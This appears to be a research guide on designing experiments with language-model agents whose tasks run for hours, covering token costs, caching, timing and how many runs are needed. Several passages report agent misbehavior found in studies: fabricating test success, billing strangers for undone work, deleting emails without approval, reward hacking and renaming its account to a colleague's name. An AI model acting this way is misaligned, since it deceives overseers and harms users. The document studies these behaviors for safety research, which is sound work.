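# Running experiments on language-model agents whose tasks last hours or days

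## What a long agent run is and why experiments on it are slow

A language-model agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading their results. It is built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot stops after answering a message, but an agent can go on editing code or running experiments for hours without further input. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents now finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. It also reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

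Safety researchers want to know how agents behave late in such tasks, for instance whether an agent still follows an instruction from five hours ago, or admits that something failed. A researcher gives an agent a task, waits until it stops, examines what it did, and repeats this until there are enough runs to tell a pattern from chance. This takes an afternoon if the task lasts ten minutes, but it can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars if the task lasts eight hours.

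### How an agent works

The model only reads and writes text. The software around it, which is called the scaffold (or, by many authors, the harness), does everything else. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and the history so far. The model replies, perhaps with a request to run a program's tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the output to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. A turn is one model response and the tool result that follows it. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on turns, time or tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents in much the same way, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

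Any result therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in three scaffolds on the same 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of them in one scaffold and 45% in another.

A model's context is the text it can see at a given turn. The model carries nothing else over from one turn to the next, although the agent can reread files it has saved. Context has a maximum size, about a million tokens for several recent models, and a run of several hours can exceed it. Most scaffolds handle this with compaction. When the context is 90 to 95% full, the scaffold typically prompts the model to summarize the work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary. The next summary builds on that one. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied multi-hour runs,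 in which the OpenAI models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average when compaction started at a low threshold of 160,000 tokens.

A run, also called an episode or a trial, is one attempt by an agent at one task. It produces a trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls, results and changes to the environment (the files, programs and accounts the agent can act on). Two runs of the same agent on the same task will differ, because the model's output is partly random and a small difference at turn 10 can change all the later work.

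### Measures of length

A run can be long in turns, tokens, clock time, or the time a person would need for the same work. A run that is long by one of these measures can be short by another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run was long in turns, with 98 actions, but lasted only 22 minutes. Only two of the actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

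Clock time can also overstate how much work an agent did. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One of them chose to sleep for more than 40 hours straight.

Human working time measures how hard a task is. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses it for the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task of eight human hours may well make for a much shorter run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the two kinds of figure side by side. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly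 five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only one stretch of uninterrupted work in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. (Anthropic calls such a stretch a "turn", though it can contain many model responses.)

A run can also take longer than its task requires. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Simply comparing long runs with short ones can therefore mislead. If the long runs contain more false reports, length may not be the cause, because a test that keeps failing both prolongs the run and gives the agent something to misreport.

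A long task also doesn't always mean a long context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the two as independent, because a scaffold that often summarizes the context (compaction) can complete a task of very many steps within a small one. A researcher who suspects that compaction causes some behavior should count compactions, because the length of the run in hours is a poor substitute for that count.

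### Capability and behavior

An experiment can test whether the agent can do the task or study how it acts while trying. To measure capability, a grader (usually a program) inspects the final state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A capability experiment needs only the database, but an experiment on behavior also needs the agent's closing message, because a mismatch between the two is the finding.

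Safety researchers look for this kind of misreporting. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, the agent running on Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Researchers also look for agents that drift from their instructions or exceed their permissions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example of both, in which compaction drops the user's condition on how an email assistant should proceed, and the assistant then deletes 10 emails without approval.

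A pass-or-fail score doesn't record how the agent behaved. An agent that fails and says so gets the same zero as one that fails and claims success. The behavior being studied can also be so rare that it doesn't appear in most runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest rate of misaligned behavior in OpenAI's chart for GPT-5.6 Sol was about a quarter of a percent of real coding tasks.

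### Why some behavior appears only late

Long runs can reveal failures that short ones miss, most simply because they give an agent more turns in which to fail. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance per turn of doing something it should not will do it in about 4% of 400-turn runs, even if that chance stays constant throughout. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions, and reports that internal use of such a model exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Many short runs can supply as many turns as a few long ones, but they are not a full substitute because some behavior depends on what has already happened in the run.

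An agent can misreport a failed test only after a test has failed. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs for the step at which each went wrong. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, while the first visible sign typically came around step 16. The agent fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of that fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. These runs were short, with a median of 27 steps, and most of the models date from 2025, so the figures don't show how agents behave six hours into a task. They do link fabrication to a stage of failure, and that stage may come very late in a long task.

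Compaction can remove instructions from the model's context. On a benchmark where agents rebuild existing programs, Salle and colleagues counted how many of three rules against cheating were missing from each compaction summary. On average, 0.92 were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The missing rules cannot have started the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first compaction. Whether lost instructions cause much misbehavior in other settings still needs testing.

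Some models also behave differently near the end of their context. In an engineering post on scaffolds for long-running coding, Anthropic describes models that start wrapping up their work early as they approach what they take to be the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this strongly but Opus 4.5 hardly did it at all, so an effect that appears late in one model's runs may be gone from its successor a few months later.

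### An eight-hour coding run

In an invented example, an agent receives a code repository, a feature to build, and an instruction to state at the end which tests pass. In some runs, a test fails late on and the agent cannot get it to pass. The agent usually reports the failure, but occasionally it reports that the test passed.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Length of a run, on the clock | 8 hours |
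| Turns per run | 400 |
| Cost per run | $100 |
| Runs in which a test fails around hour six and the agent cannot fix it | 40% |
| False final reports among those runs | 5% |
| False final reports among all runs | 2% |

The researcher wants to measure and reduce the rate of false reports. At an even pace, each turn lasts 72 seconds, so hour six falls around turn 300. A hundred runs take 800 hours of agent time and cost $10,000, or $100 each. That cost is realistic, since a run in Anthropic's post that built a music production program took about 4 hours and cost $124. On average, 40 of the hundred runs contain the broken test and two end in a false report.

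The 2% is a product, 0.40 × 0.05, so it falls if the agent gets stuck less often or if it misreports less often when stuck. Suppose a better model fixes half of the tests the agent previously couldn't fix. The overall rate drops to 1%, even though the agent is as likely as before to misreport when it is stuck. A researcher who records only the overall rate will mistake this gain in capability for a gain in honesty.

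### The experimental loop

Suppose the researcher thinks that adding a sentence to the instructions, asking for a list of all failing tests, will reduce false reports. Designing that experiment may take an hour, and launching it requires preparing a separate copy of the environment for every run. A hundred eight-hour runs finish in about eight hours in parallel, instead of 800 in sequence, if the model provider's servers keep up. Adding more machines can't make the wait shorter than one run. The researcher may not discover a mistake in the set-up, such as a missing software package, until hour six, and would then lose the day.

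Next the researcher grades the runs, here by comparing each final report with the test log, and reads trajectories to learn why the runs got those grades. If a report is false, the agent might have made it up or misread the log. A hundred runs contain 40,000 turns. Zhao and colleagues had a model draft the labels for their 63,000 steps, and two people then independently checked each failed run.

In a loop of this sort, METR launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, which in theory should take around a day. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people review runs that may contain reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader). So the agent's working time can be the smaller part of the delay, and a method that shortens only the runs does not reduce the time spent on review.

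Turnaround is the time from deciding on an experiment to having a result that can guide the next one. It matters because the first design is rarely right. Anthropic's post describes taking several rounds to tune an agent that checks other agents' work. Each round meant reading the agent's logs, finding its bad judgments, rewriting its instructions and running it again. At one round a day, which is optimistic for the eight-hour run, five rounds take a working week. At a hundred runs per round, those five rounds cost $50,000.

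### Ways to save time

Most of the shortcuts use a proxy, a cheaper measurement in place of the one that the researcher wants.

- Truncation stops every run at a fixed number of turns, tokens or hours; in the example, a cut at hour four would halve the bill and miss every false report.
- Partial credit scores the parts of a task that the agent has completed, so that an unfinished or failed run still yields information.
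- A snapshot saves the environment and the agent's history at some point, such as just after the test fails, and the researcher resumes from it many times, each continuation being a branch.
- A recorded run from one model can serve as the opening for another, which takes over at hour six without having done the first six hours.
- A synthetic history goes further and places invented earlier turns in the context as if the model had produced them (a prefilled history), at the risk of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is in a test.
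- A shorter task can present the same broken test within minutes.
- Extrapolation fits a trend to tasks or models that are cheap to measure and extends it to the long runs.
- A combined design takes many cheap measurements and uses a few full runs to correct them.

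## Estimating what a run costs and how long it takes

Model providers charge by the token, at one rate for input (the text the model reads) and a higher rate for output (the text it writes). A long run costs more than you would expect from the length of its transcript, because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model at every turn. A run that produces 200,000 tokens of history can require the model to read 40 million tokens.

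### The token bill

Suppose each turn adds *a* tokens to the history, counting the model's response and the tool result. The model reads *a* tokens at turn 1, 2*a* at turn 2 and *Ta* at the last turn, *T*. The total is

*a*(1 + 2 + … + *T*) = *aT*(*T* + 1)/2.

If each turn adds 500 tokens and the model is sent the whole history every turn, a 400-turn run processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 400) = 500 × 80,200, or 40.1 million input tokens. Doubling the run to 800 turns roughly quadruples the total, to 160 million. The instructions and tool descriptions are also sent every turn, so 10,000 tokens of them would add 4 million to the 400-turn run.

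OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for the company's most capable model, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens. At that rate, the 40.1 million input tokens alone would cost $401. Prompt caching greatly reduces this cost. The provider saves its computation on the start of a text and reuses it at a discount when the next request begins with exactly the same text. This suits agents well because each request is the previous one with a little added at the end. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how each request reads the earlier conversation from the cache and writes only the latest exchange to it. Of the 40.1 million tokens, 39.9 million are then discounted cache reads.

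Output tokens add to the bill. Suppose the model in the eight-hour coding run writes 2,900 tokens a turn, nearly all of it reasoning that does not stay in the history. The total is 1.16 million output tokens, which accounts for the example's $100. The table compares this bill with the one for Claude Fable 5.2, at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Tokens over 400 turns | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
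| --- | --- | --- |
| History read from the cache (39.9 million) | $39.90 | $7.98 |
| New text written to the cache (0.2 million) | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Output (1.16 million) | $58.00 | $46.40 |
| Total | $100.40 | $56.38 |
| Total without caching | $459.00 | $367.20 |

Fable's ordinary input price is only 20% lower than Astra's, but its cache-read price is 80% lower. For long runs, the cache-read price therefore matters more than the ordinary input price. The table uses the same token count for both models, but they are unlikely to use the same number in practice. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software issues and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per issue than GPT-5.

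Studies disagree about whether reading or writing costs more. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest expense in every phase of the work. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five issues from the same benchmark, and output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Prices and the amount of reasoning a model does each explain part of the difference. The length of a run also matters, because output grows in proportion to the number of turns while re-reading grows with the square of that number. In the example on Astra, output costs more than re-reading at 400 turns. Re-reading would overtake it soon after turn 544, when the history passes 272,000 tokens and OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates.

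Late turns cost more than early ones because the total cost of re-reading grows with the square of the number of turns. If the re-reading cost of a turn is proportional to the length of the history, the first three quarters of the turns account for (3/4)² = 9/16 of the re-reading cost, and the last quarter accounts for 7/16, or 44%. In the example, the last 100 turns cost about $33 of the $100, made up of $17.50 for re-reading, $14.50 for output and a little for new text. Those turns cover the two hours after the test fails, which the researcher most wants to see. Stopping at hour four would save about $60 per run, compared with $50 if costs were spread evenly.

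### Broken caches and compaction

Caching can fail without any visible sign. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 120 caching bugs that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agent systems. In 108 of them, the agent raised no error but cost more to run, responded more slowly or had incorrect usage figures. One common mistake is to put the current time at the start of the instructions. Each request then begins differently, so the provider reprocesses the whole history at full price. In one system, rebuilding the instructions at every turn raised costs by about 75%.

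The example run would cost $459 with a broken cache. A working cache would cut that by 78%, which is near the top of the 41% to 80% range that *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured on long agent tasks with four models. A researcher who wants the agent to know the time can avoid breaking the cache by adding the time to the newest message and leaving the earlier text unchanged.

A cache entry can also expire during a ten-minute test suite, because Anthropic's default lifetime is five minutes. At turn 300 on Fable 5.2, writing the history to the cache again costs $1.50, while reading it costs 3 cents. Using entries that last an hour adds only $1.20 to the cost of the whole run, so it saves money if it prevents even one expiry that late in the run.

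With regular compaction, the total number of tokens read grows in proportion to the length of the run. Suppose the scaffold compacts the history to a 5,000-token summary after every 100 turns. The model then reads about 2.5 million tokens in each stretch of 100 turns, plus half a million for the summary in each of the three later stretches. The total falls from 40.1 million to 11.6 million. Not counting the price of writing the summaries, this would save about $28 on Astra but less than $6 on Fable 5.2.

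Those savings are a poor reason to turn compaction on. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends it to keep a task within the context limit and because responses get worse as a conversation grows. Compaction can also remove instructions, as Salle and colleagues found, so it changes the agent that the experiment is meant to study. Deleting old tool results is a lighter method, but it invalidates the cache from that point on, so Anthropic's *Context editing* advises clearing a large amount at once to make it worthwhile.

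### Where the hours go

The example run takes 72 seconds a turn, split between the model and its tools. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of whether agents can keep to a requested working time, measured about 80 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5.1. At that speed, the model takes 36 seconds to generate 2,900 tokens, which leaves 36 seconds for running tests and other commands.

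Paying for a faster model shortens only the time spent generating output. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. At the full 2.5x speed, the run would take 5.6 hours instead of 8, and the token bill would double. Anthropic also offers half-price processing for requests that can wait. An agent needs each reply before its next turn, so this discount is more useful for grading finished trajectories with a model.

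Running many agents at once can hit the provider's rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send in a given period. A hundred copies of the example run would send 8.4 million tokens a minute on average and about twice that near the end, although a provider may not count cached tokens in full. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested agents on hundreds of machines in parallel and caution that rate-limit errors may have distorted their timings. Timing a single run on its own may therefore be a poor guide to how long the same run will take alongside 99 others.

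Repeating failed runs adds whole rounds of waiting. On three of their benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Not every obstacle ruins a run, but if 10 of the 100 eight-hour runs need repeating, and one of those 10 fails again, the researcher waits through three rounds, or 24 hours, even if every run takes exactly eight hours.

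Grading can also go wrong. On one benchmark in AgentTime, 14 of 47 submissions at first scored zero because the researchers' own software had dated every file 1970, and a packaging tool that many agents used rejects dates before 1980. The researchers had to correct the dates and regrade the submissions. In the coding example, a program can compare the final reports with the test logs in minutes, but a person would need 10 hours to read the 40 runs with a broken test, at 15 minutes each.

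### Waiting for the slowest run

With enough machines, a batch of parallel runs takes as long as its slowest member. How long that is depends on how much the durations vary. One simple model is the exponential distribution, in which a run is equally likely to finish in any given minute, however long it has already been going. If the mean is eight hours and 100 runs are in progress, the first finishes after 8/100 of an hour on average. The next takes another 8/99, and so on until the last run, which takes another 8 hours on its own. The expected total is

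8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 41 hours.

Ninety of the runs finish within the first 18 hours, and the last ten take up to 23 hours more. If rate limits allow only 20 runs at a time, the whole batch takes about 61 hours.

Repeated runs of one task probably vary less than this. In Smékal's experiment, about two thirds of identical runs typically cost within a factor of 1.34 of the median. If durations vary as much, the slowest of 100 runs takes about 16 hours. But Smékal's tasks were short, with average costs between 12 and 56 cents a run depending on how much the model reasoned, and eight-hour tasks give an agent more time to get stuck. On the 500 software issues that Bai and colleagues used, the most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same issue. A plan for the example should allow for anything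 between 16 and 41 hours.

Analyzing only the first 90 runs to finish would bias the result. The slower runs are likely to include agents that are still struggling with a broken test, and those are the runs that can end in a false report.

### What real experiments have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of less than $2 each. Running them in parallel cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Costs varied widely by benchmark, from an average of $13 per model on the cheapest to over $450 on the most expensive. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

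The choice of scaffold affects cost too. On that same benchmark, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points. The team also had to discard its results for one scaffold because it discovered, only after paying for the runs, that the scaffold contained examples from the test.

AgentTime spent more on far fewer runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents 222 tasks, each at three requested durations ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. The main experiment took about 1,700 agent-hours and 3,442 attempts, about 1.7 for each of the 1,991 runs in its central comparison. Some of the extra attempts may not have been failures, but a budget for only one attempt per result is too small. The whole project, including several smaller experiments, cost about $93,000, of which $86,000 went to model access and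 $7,000 to rented machines. The comparison has only one run per agent for each task and duration, so the study cannot separate the effect of the requested time on a single task from ordinary variation between runs.

METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, though the runs alone should take a day, partly because of the work before and after them. Beforehand, staff connect the new model, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a separate set of practice tasks. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough tokens to finish, and use language models, keywords and manual checks to search for reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs. In the coding example, a clear rule for what counts as a false report might save days of review.

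### Do longer tasks cost more than they should?

Analysts using METR's data disagree about whether agents become more expensive, relative to people, as tasks get longer. One calculation, from December 2025, is based on a chart of the time horizon each model reaches under different caps on spending per task. Dividing the cap by the horizon gives an hourly price. For GPT-5, this rises from about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, which matches the cost of the human engineers in the chart. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly prices. If that pattern continued, few people would pay for agents to do very long tasks when agents first became able to do them.

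A 2026 reply instead measures the cost of successful runs. For tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, recent models cost about 3% as much as a person, and that share has not risen from one model to the next. The reply also identifies a flaw in the first calculation. The cap has to be high enough for the longest tasks a model completes, because those tasks raise its horizon, but most tasks near the horizon cost much less than the cap. GPT-5 needed a cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon between one and two hours, yet its typical success on tasks of that length cost $1.29. The reply has the better measure of cost relative to labor, though it probably understates the cost of agents a little, since the long tasks they complete are likely to be the cheap ones.

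If an agent costs 3% of what a human would at every task length, an eight-hour task still costs eight times as much as a one-hour task. The researcher also pays for failed runs, and Bai and colleagues found that eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 issues they all failed to solve than on the 230 they all solved. False reports come from runs where the agent is stuck, so a budget based on successful runs will probably be too low.

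The price of an existing model can fall quickly. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and a cut of that size would bring the $100 run down to $20. But safety researchers usually want to study the newest model, and its price need not fall. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, half the price of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but $10 for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces prices a fifth lower than the previous version's, a much smaller cut than o3's.

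Newer models may also work for longer. In AgentTime, the same set of 666 runs cost about $3,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $9,000 with Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with Astra. Astra's prices per token are only 2.5 times Sol's, so it must also have used more tokens, or more expensive kinds of them. Cheaper models are useful for finding mistakes in the set-up before the expensive runs begin.

### Budgeting from three to five pilot runs

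Other ways of predicting the cost, such as human estimates of difficulty, work badly. Bai and colleagues found that 11% of the issues rated at over an hour of human work used fewer tokens than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes. Agents' own estimates are not much better. The models in that study underestimated how many tokens they would need, and those in AgentTime misjudged their own running times, typically by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 and usually by guessing too high.

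A few real runs make a cost estimate much more accurate. Smékal predicted what a new task would cost under 32 other combinations of instructions and reasoning effort, using the pattern of costs from four earlier tasks. With no run of the new task, the typical error was 161%. One run reduced it to 36%, three to 29% and ten to 25%. After three runs, 1.8 times the prediction covered the true cost in 90% of the combinations. These figures come from one model and five short tasks, so for an eight-hour run the multiplier is only a starting point.

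Three pilots give a reasonable estimate of the typical cost, but they can easily miss an expensive kind of run. In the coding example, 40% of runs contain the broken test. The chance that no pilot contains it is 22% (0.6³) with three pilots and 8% with five, so five is the better choice here.

1. **Check the set-up with a run of about 20 turns.** The provider's usage figures should show cache reads growing at every turn. Running the grader on this unfinished attempt will show whether it works at all.
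2. **Run the five pilots to the end, in parallel,** with the model, scaffold and instructions planned for the experiment. Record the four kinds of token (uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output) for each turn, and the times at which the model and each tool start and finish.
3. **Calculate the average cost, and look separately at the runs in which the agent got stuck.** If these cost much more, weight the two groups by how often each is likely to occur. Suppose the pilots cost $84, $91, $97, $108 and $120, with no clear difference between the groups. The average is $100.
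4. **Multiply by the number of runs, then allow for repeats and surprises.** The number depends on how rare the behavior is; with 100 runs the estimate is $10,000. Repeating a tenth of them brings it to $11,000. The experiment will also change the instructions, so applying Smékal's multiplier gives a reserve of about $20,000.
5. **Grade and read the pilots as carefully as the real runs, and time it.** This often costs more working time than anything else, and the pilots are the cheapest place to discover that two reviewers disagree about what counts as a false report.
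6. **Add up the calendar.** The pilots take a day, the main batch up to two days, the repeats another day and the reading a little over one. A single round of an experiment with eight-hour runs therefore takes about a working week.

The researcher should also set a spending limit for each run, well above the cost of the most expensive pilot, so that an agent caught in a loop cannot use up the reserve overnight. A limit close to the average would cut off many of the runs where the agent is stuck. The researcher can also check the cost by launching 20 runs before the other 80. If the first 20 average $150, the researcher has spent $3,000 and can still change the plan.

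## Deciding how many runs are needed

The 100 runs assumed in the budget above are enough to show whether an agent usually finishes a task, but far too few to show that a new instruction has halved a behavior that occurs in 2% of runs. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the outcome is, how large a change the researcher wants to detect, and whether the result should apply to one task or to many.

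### Variation between tasks and between repeats

An agent's average score is uncertain because tasks differ in difficulty and because the agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. METR found both kinds of variation in GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and succeeded on only some attempts at the rest.

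Let *p* be the agent's chance of passing a particular task. The between-task variance, *B*, is the variance of *p* across tasks. The within-task variance, *W*, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. If a researcher draws *n* tasks at random and runs each one *k* times, the variance of the average score is

(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this decomposition for language-model evaluations. Repeating each task more times shrinks only *W*/*k*, while adding tasks shrinks the whole expression.

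If GPT-5 passes each task in METR's variable third half the time, then *B* is 1/6 and *W* is 1/12. The table shows four ways to allocate 60 runs given these values. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 3 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 13.4 |

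With ten tasks, even unlimited repeats would only bring the error down to 12.9 points.

The intraclass correlation, *B*/(*B* + *W*), is the share of the variance that lies between tasks. Here it is two thirds. Its inverse, 1.5, is the largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a median limit of 1.34 for 16 models on 99 programming problems. About 80% of the problems came out the same way on all five attempts. Those models wrote a single answer without using tools, and agents can be much less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires tool use. The intraclass correlation was 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest level but 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest, where repeats could cut the variance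 by a factor of 3.3. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot with two or three runs per task is enough for a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation.

A common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent. For ten tasks with six runs each, that gives a standard error of 6.5 points, about half the true value. Zhou and colleagues found an understatement of the same size in their data for conclusions about new problems. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a formula for confidence intervals that makes this mistake, although it contradicts the decomposition they use later in the paper.

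New tasks also cost money to build. METR, for example, pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks so that it knows how long they take. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of repeats as

*k* = √(*W*/*B* × cost of a new task / cost of a run).

With the METR-like values and runs that cost $100 each, about three runs per task is best if a task costs $2,000 to build. METR uses six runs per task, which would be best if each task cost $7,200 to build.

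### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Repeats are more useful when two agents attempt the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out, leaving only variation in how much better one agent does than the other on each task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the noise from repeated attempts was usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. In one case, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point attempted 500 software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The task noise was about a sixth of the repeat noise, so averaging 36 attempts per issue would let a researcher detect a difference about a quarter as large as with one attempt per issue. The researcher in the coding example is comparing an agent with and without one extra sentence, so both versions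 should get the same tasks, and repeating those tasks is a reasonable use of the budget.

An agent's score can vary substantially between repeats, even on a large benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on the same 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point improvement (80% power) requires two passes through the benchmark per agent. A 2-point improvement requires nine passes, or 4,500 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement requires 36 passes.

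The number rises this quickly because it depends on the inverse square of the difference. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) gives similar calculations for methods that automatically improve an agent's scaffold. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, detecting a 6.6-point gap between two methods takes six independent runs of each, and detecting a 1.2-point gap takes 181. A quarter of the gaps reported in nine papers on such methods were 1.2 points or smaller.

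Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, doesn't solve the problem of variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings, and one model's score fell from 31% to 20%. Small differences in the servers' arithmetic are enough to make two runs diverge, and most pairs did so within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and eventually failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the issue. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model under study and can increase the variance between questions.

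### How length affects the noise

You might expect results to get noisier as tasks get longer, but this is true only up to a point. Suppose that each step fails with chance *e*, independently of the others, and that one failure ruins the task. The chance of success after *T* steps is

*q* = (1 − *e*)^*T*,

and the variance of the result is *q*(1 − *q*). This is largest when *q* is one half, which happens at about *T* = 0.69/*e*. If *e* is 0.25%, the noise peaks at 277 steps. By 1,500 steps the agent succeeds only 2% of the time, and the results hardly vary because nearly all of them are failures.

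Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, start from the same assumptions but place the peak in variance at 1/*e*, or 400 steps. Those assumptions actually put it at 0.69/*e*. The paper uses the expression *eT*(1 − *e*)^(*T*−1), the probability of exactly one failure, which is an upper bound on the variance but peaks at a different length. At 1/*e* the bound is about 0.37, although the variance of a pass-or-fail result cannot exceed 0.25. The error makes little practical difference, since the variance at 1/*e* is still 93% of its maximum.

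Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times per task in each of two scaffolds, and divided the variance on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The ratio was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four strongest models and 0.26 for the weakest. Most of this follows from the pass rates alone, though they treat a high ratio as a sign of capability. The variance of a pass/fail result is largest when the pass rate is 50%. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93% on shorter tasks to 83% on longer ones, which should give a ratio of 2.2 (the paper reports 2.5). Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18% to 5%, which should give a ratio of 0.31 (the paper reports 0.26).

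Success also fell faster than the simple model predicts. Qwen3 30B passed 22% of the long tasks, but Khanal and colleagues had expected 33%. They attribute the gap to errors that make further errors more likely. That can't be the whole explanation, because errors that cluster leave more runs with no errors. It seems more likely that individual steps are harder in long tasks, or become harder as the task goes on.

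Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, also found the most inconsistency at middling success rates. They ran coding agents on four scientific tasks, with five runs for each configuration of model, instructions and time limit. On a task where agents submitted an answer in 95% of runs, 18% of configurations submitted one in some runs but not others. On a task where agents submitted an answer in 62% of runs, that share was 72%. They conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. Their runs lasted at most 20 minutes, so repeating them took little time.

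Three runs are often too few at these middling rates. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in controlled steps, and uses three runs per setting. In one part, GPT-5 models plan the movements of two simulated robot arms.

| Task length | Average success | Standard deviation across three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.93 | 0.06 |
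| Second | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Longest | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The spread is largest in the middle, as expected, but the data can't pinpoint the peak. A standard 95% confidence interval for the third row runs from 0 to 0.83, which includes the averages in the second and fourth rows. The overall decline from 0.93 to 0.07 is still clear.

### The 2% behavior in the eight-hour run

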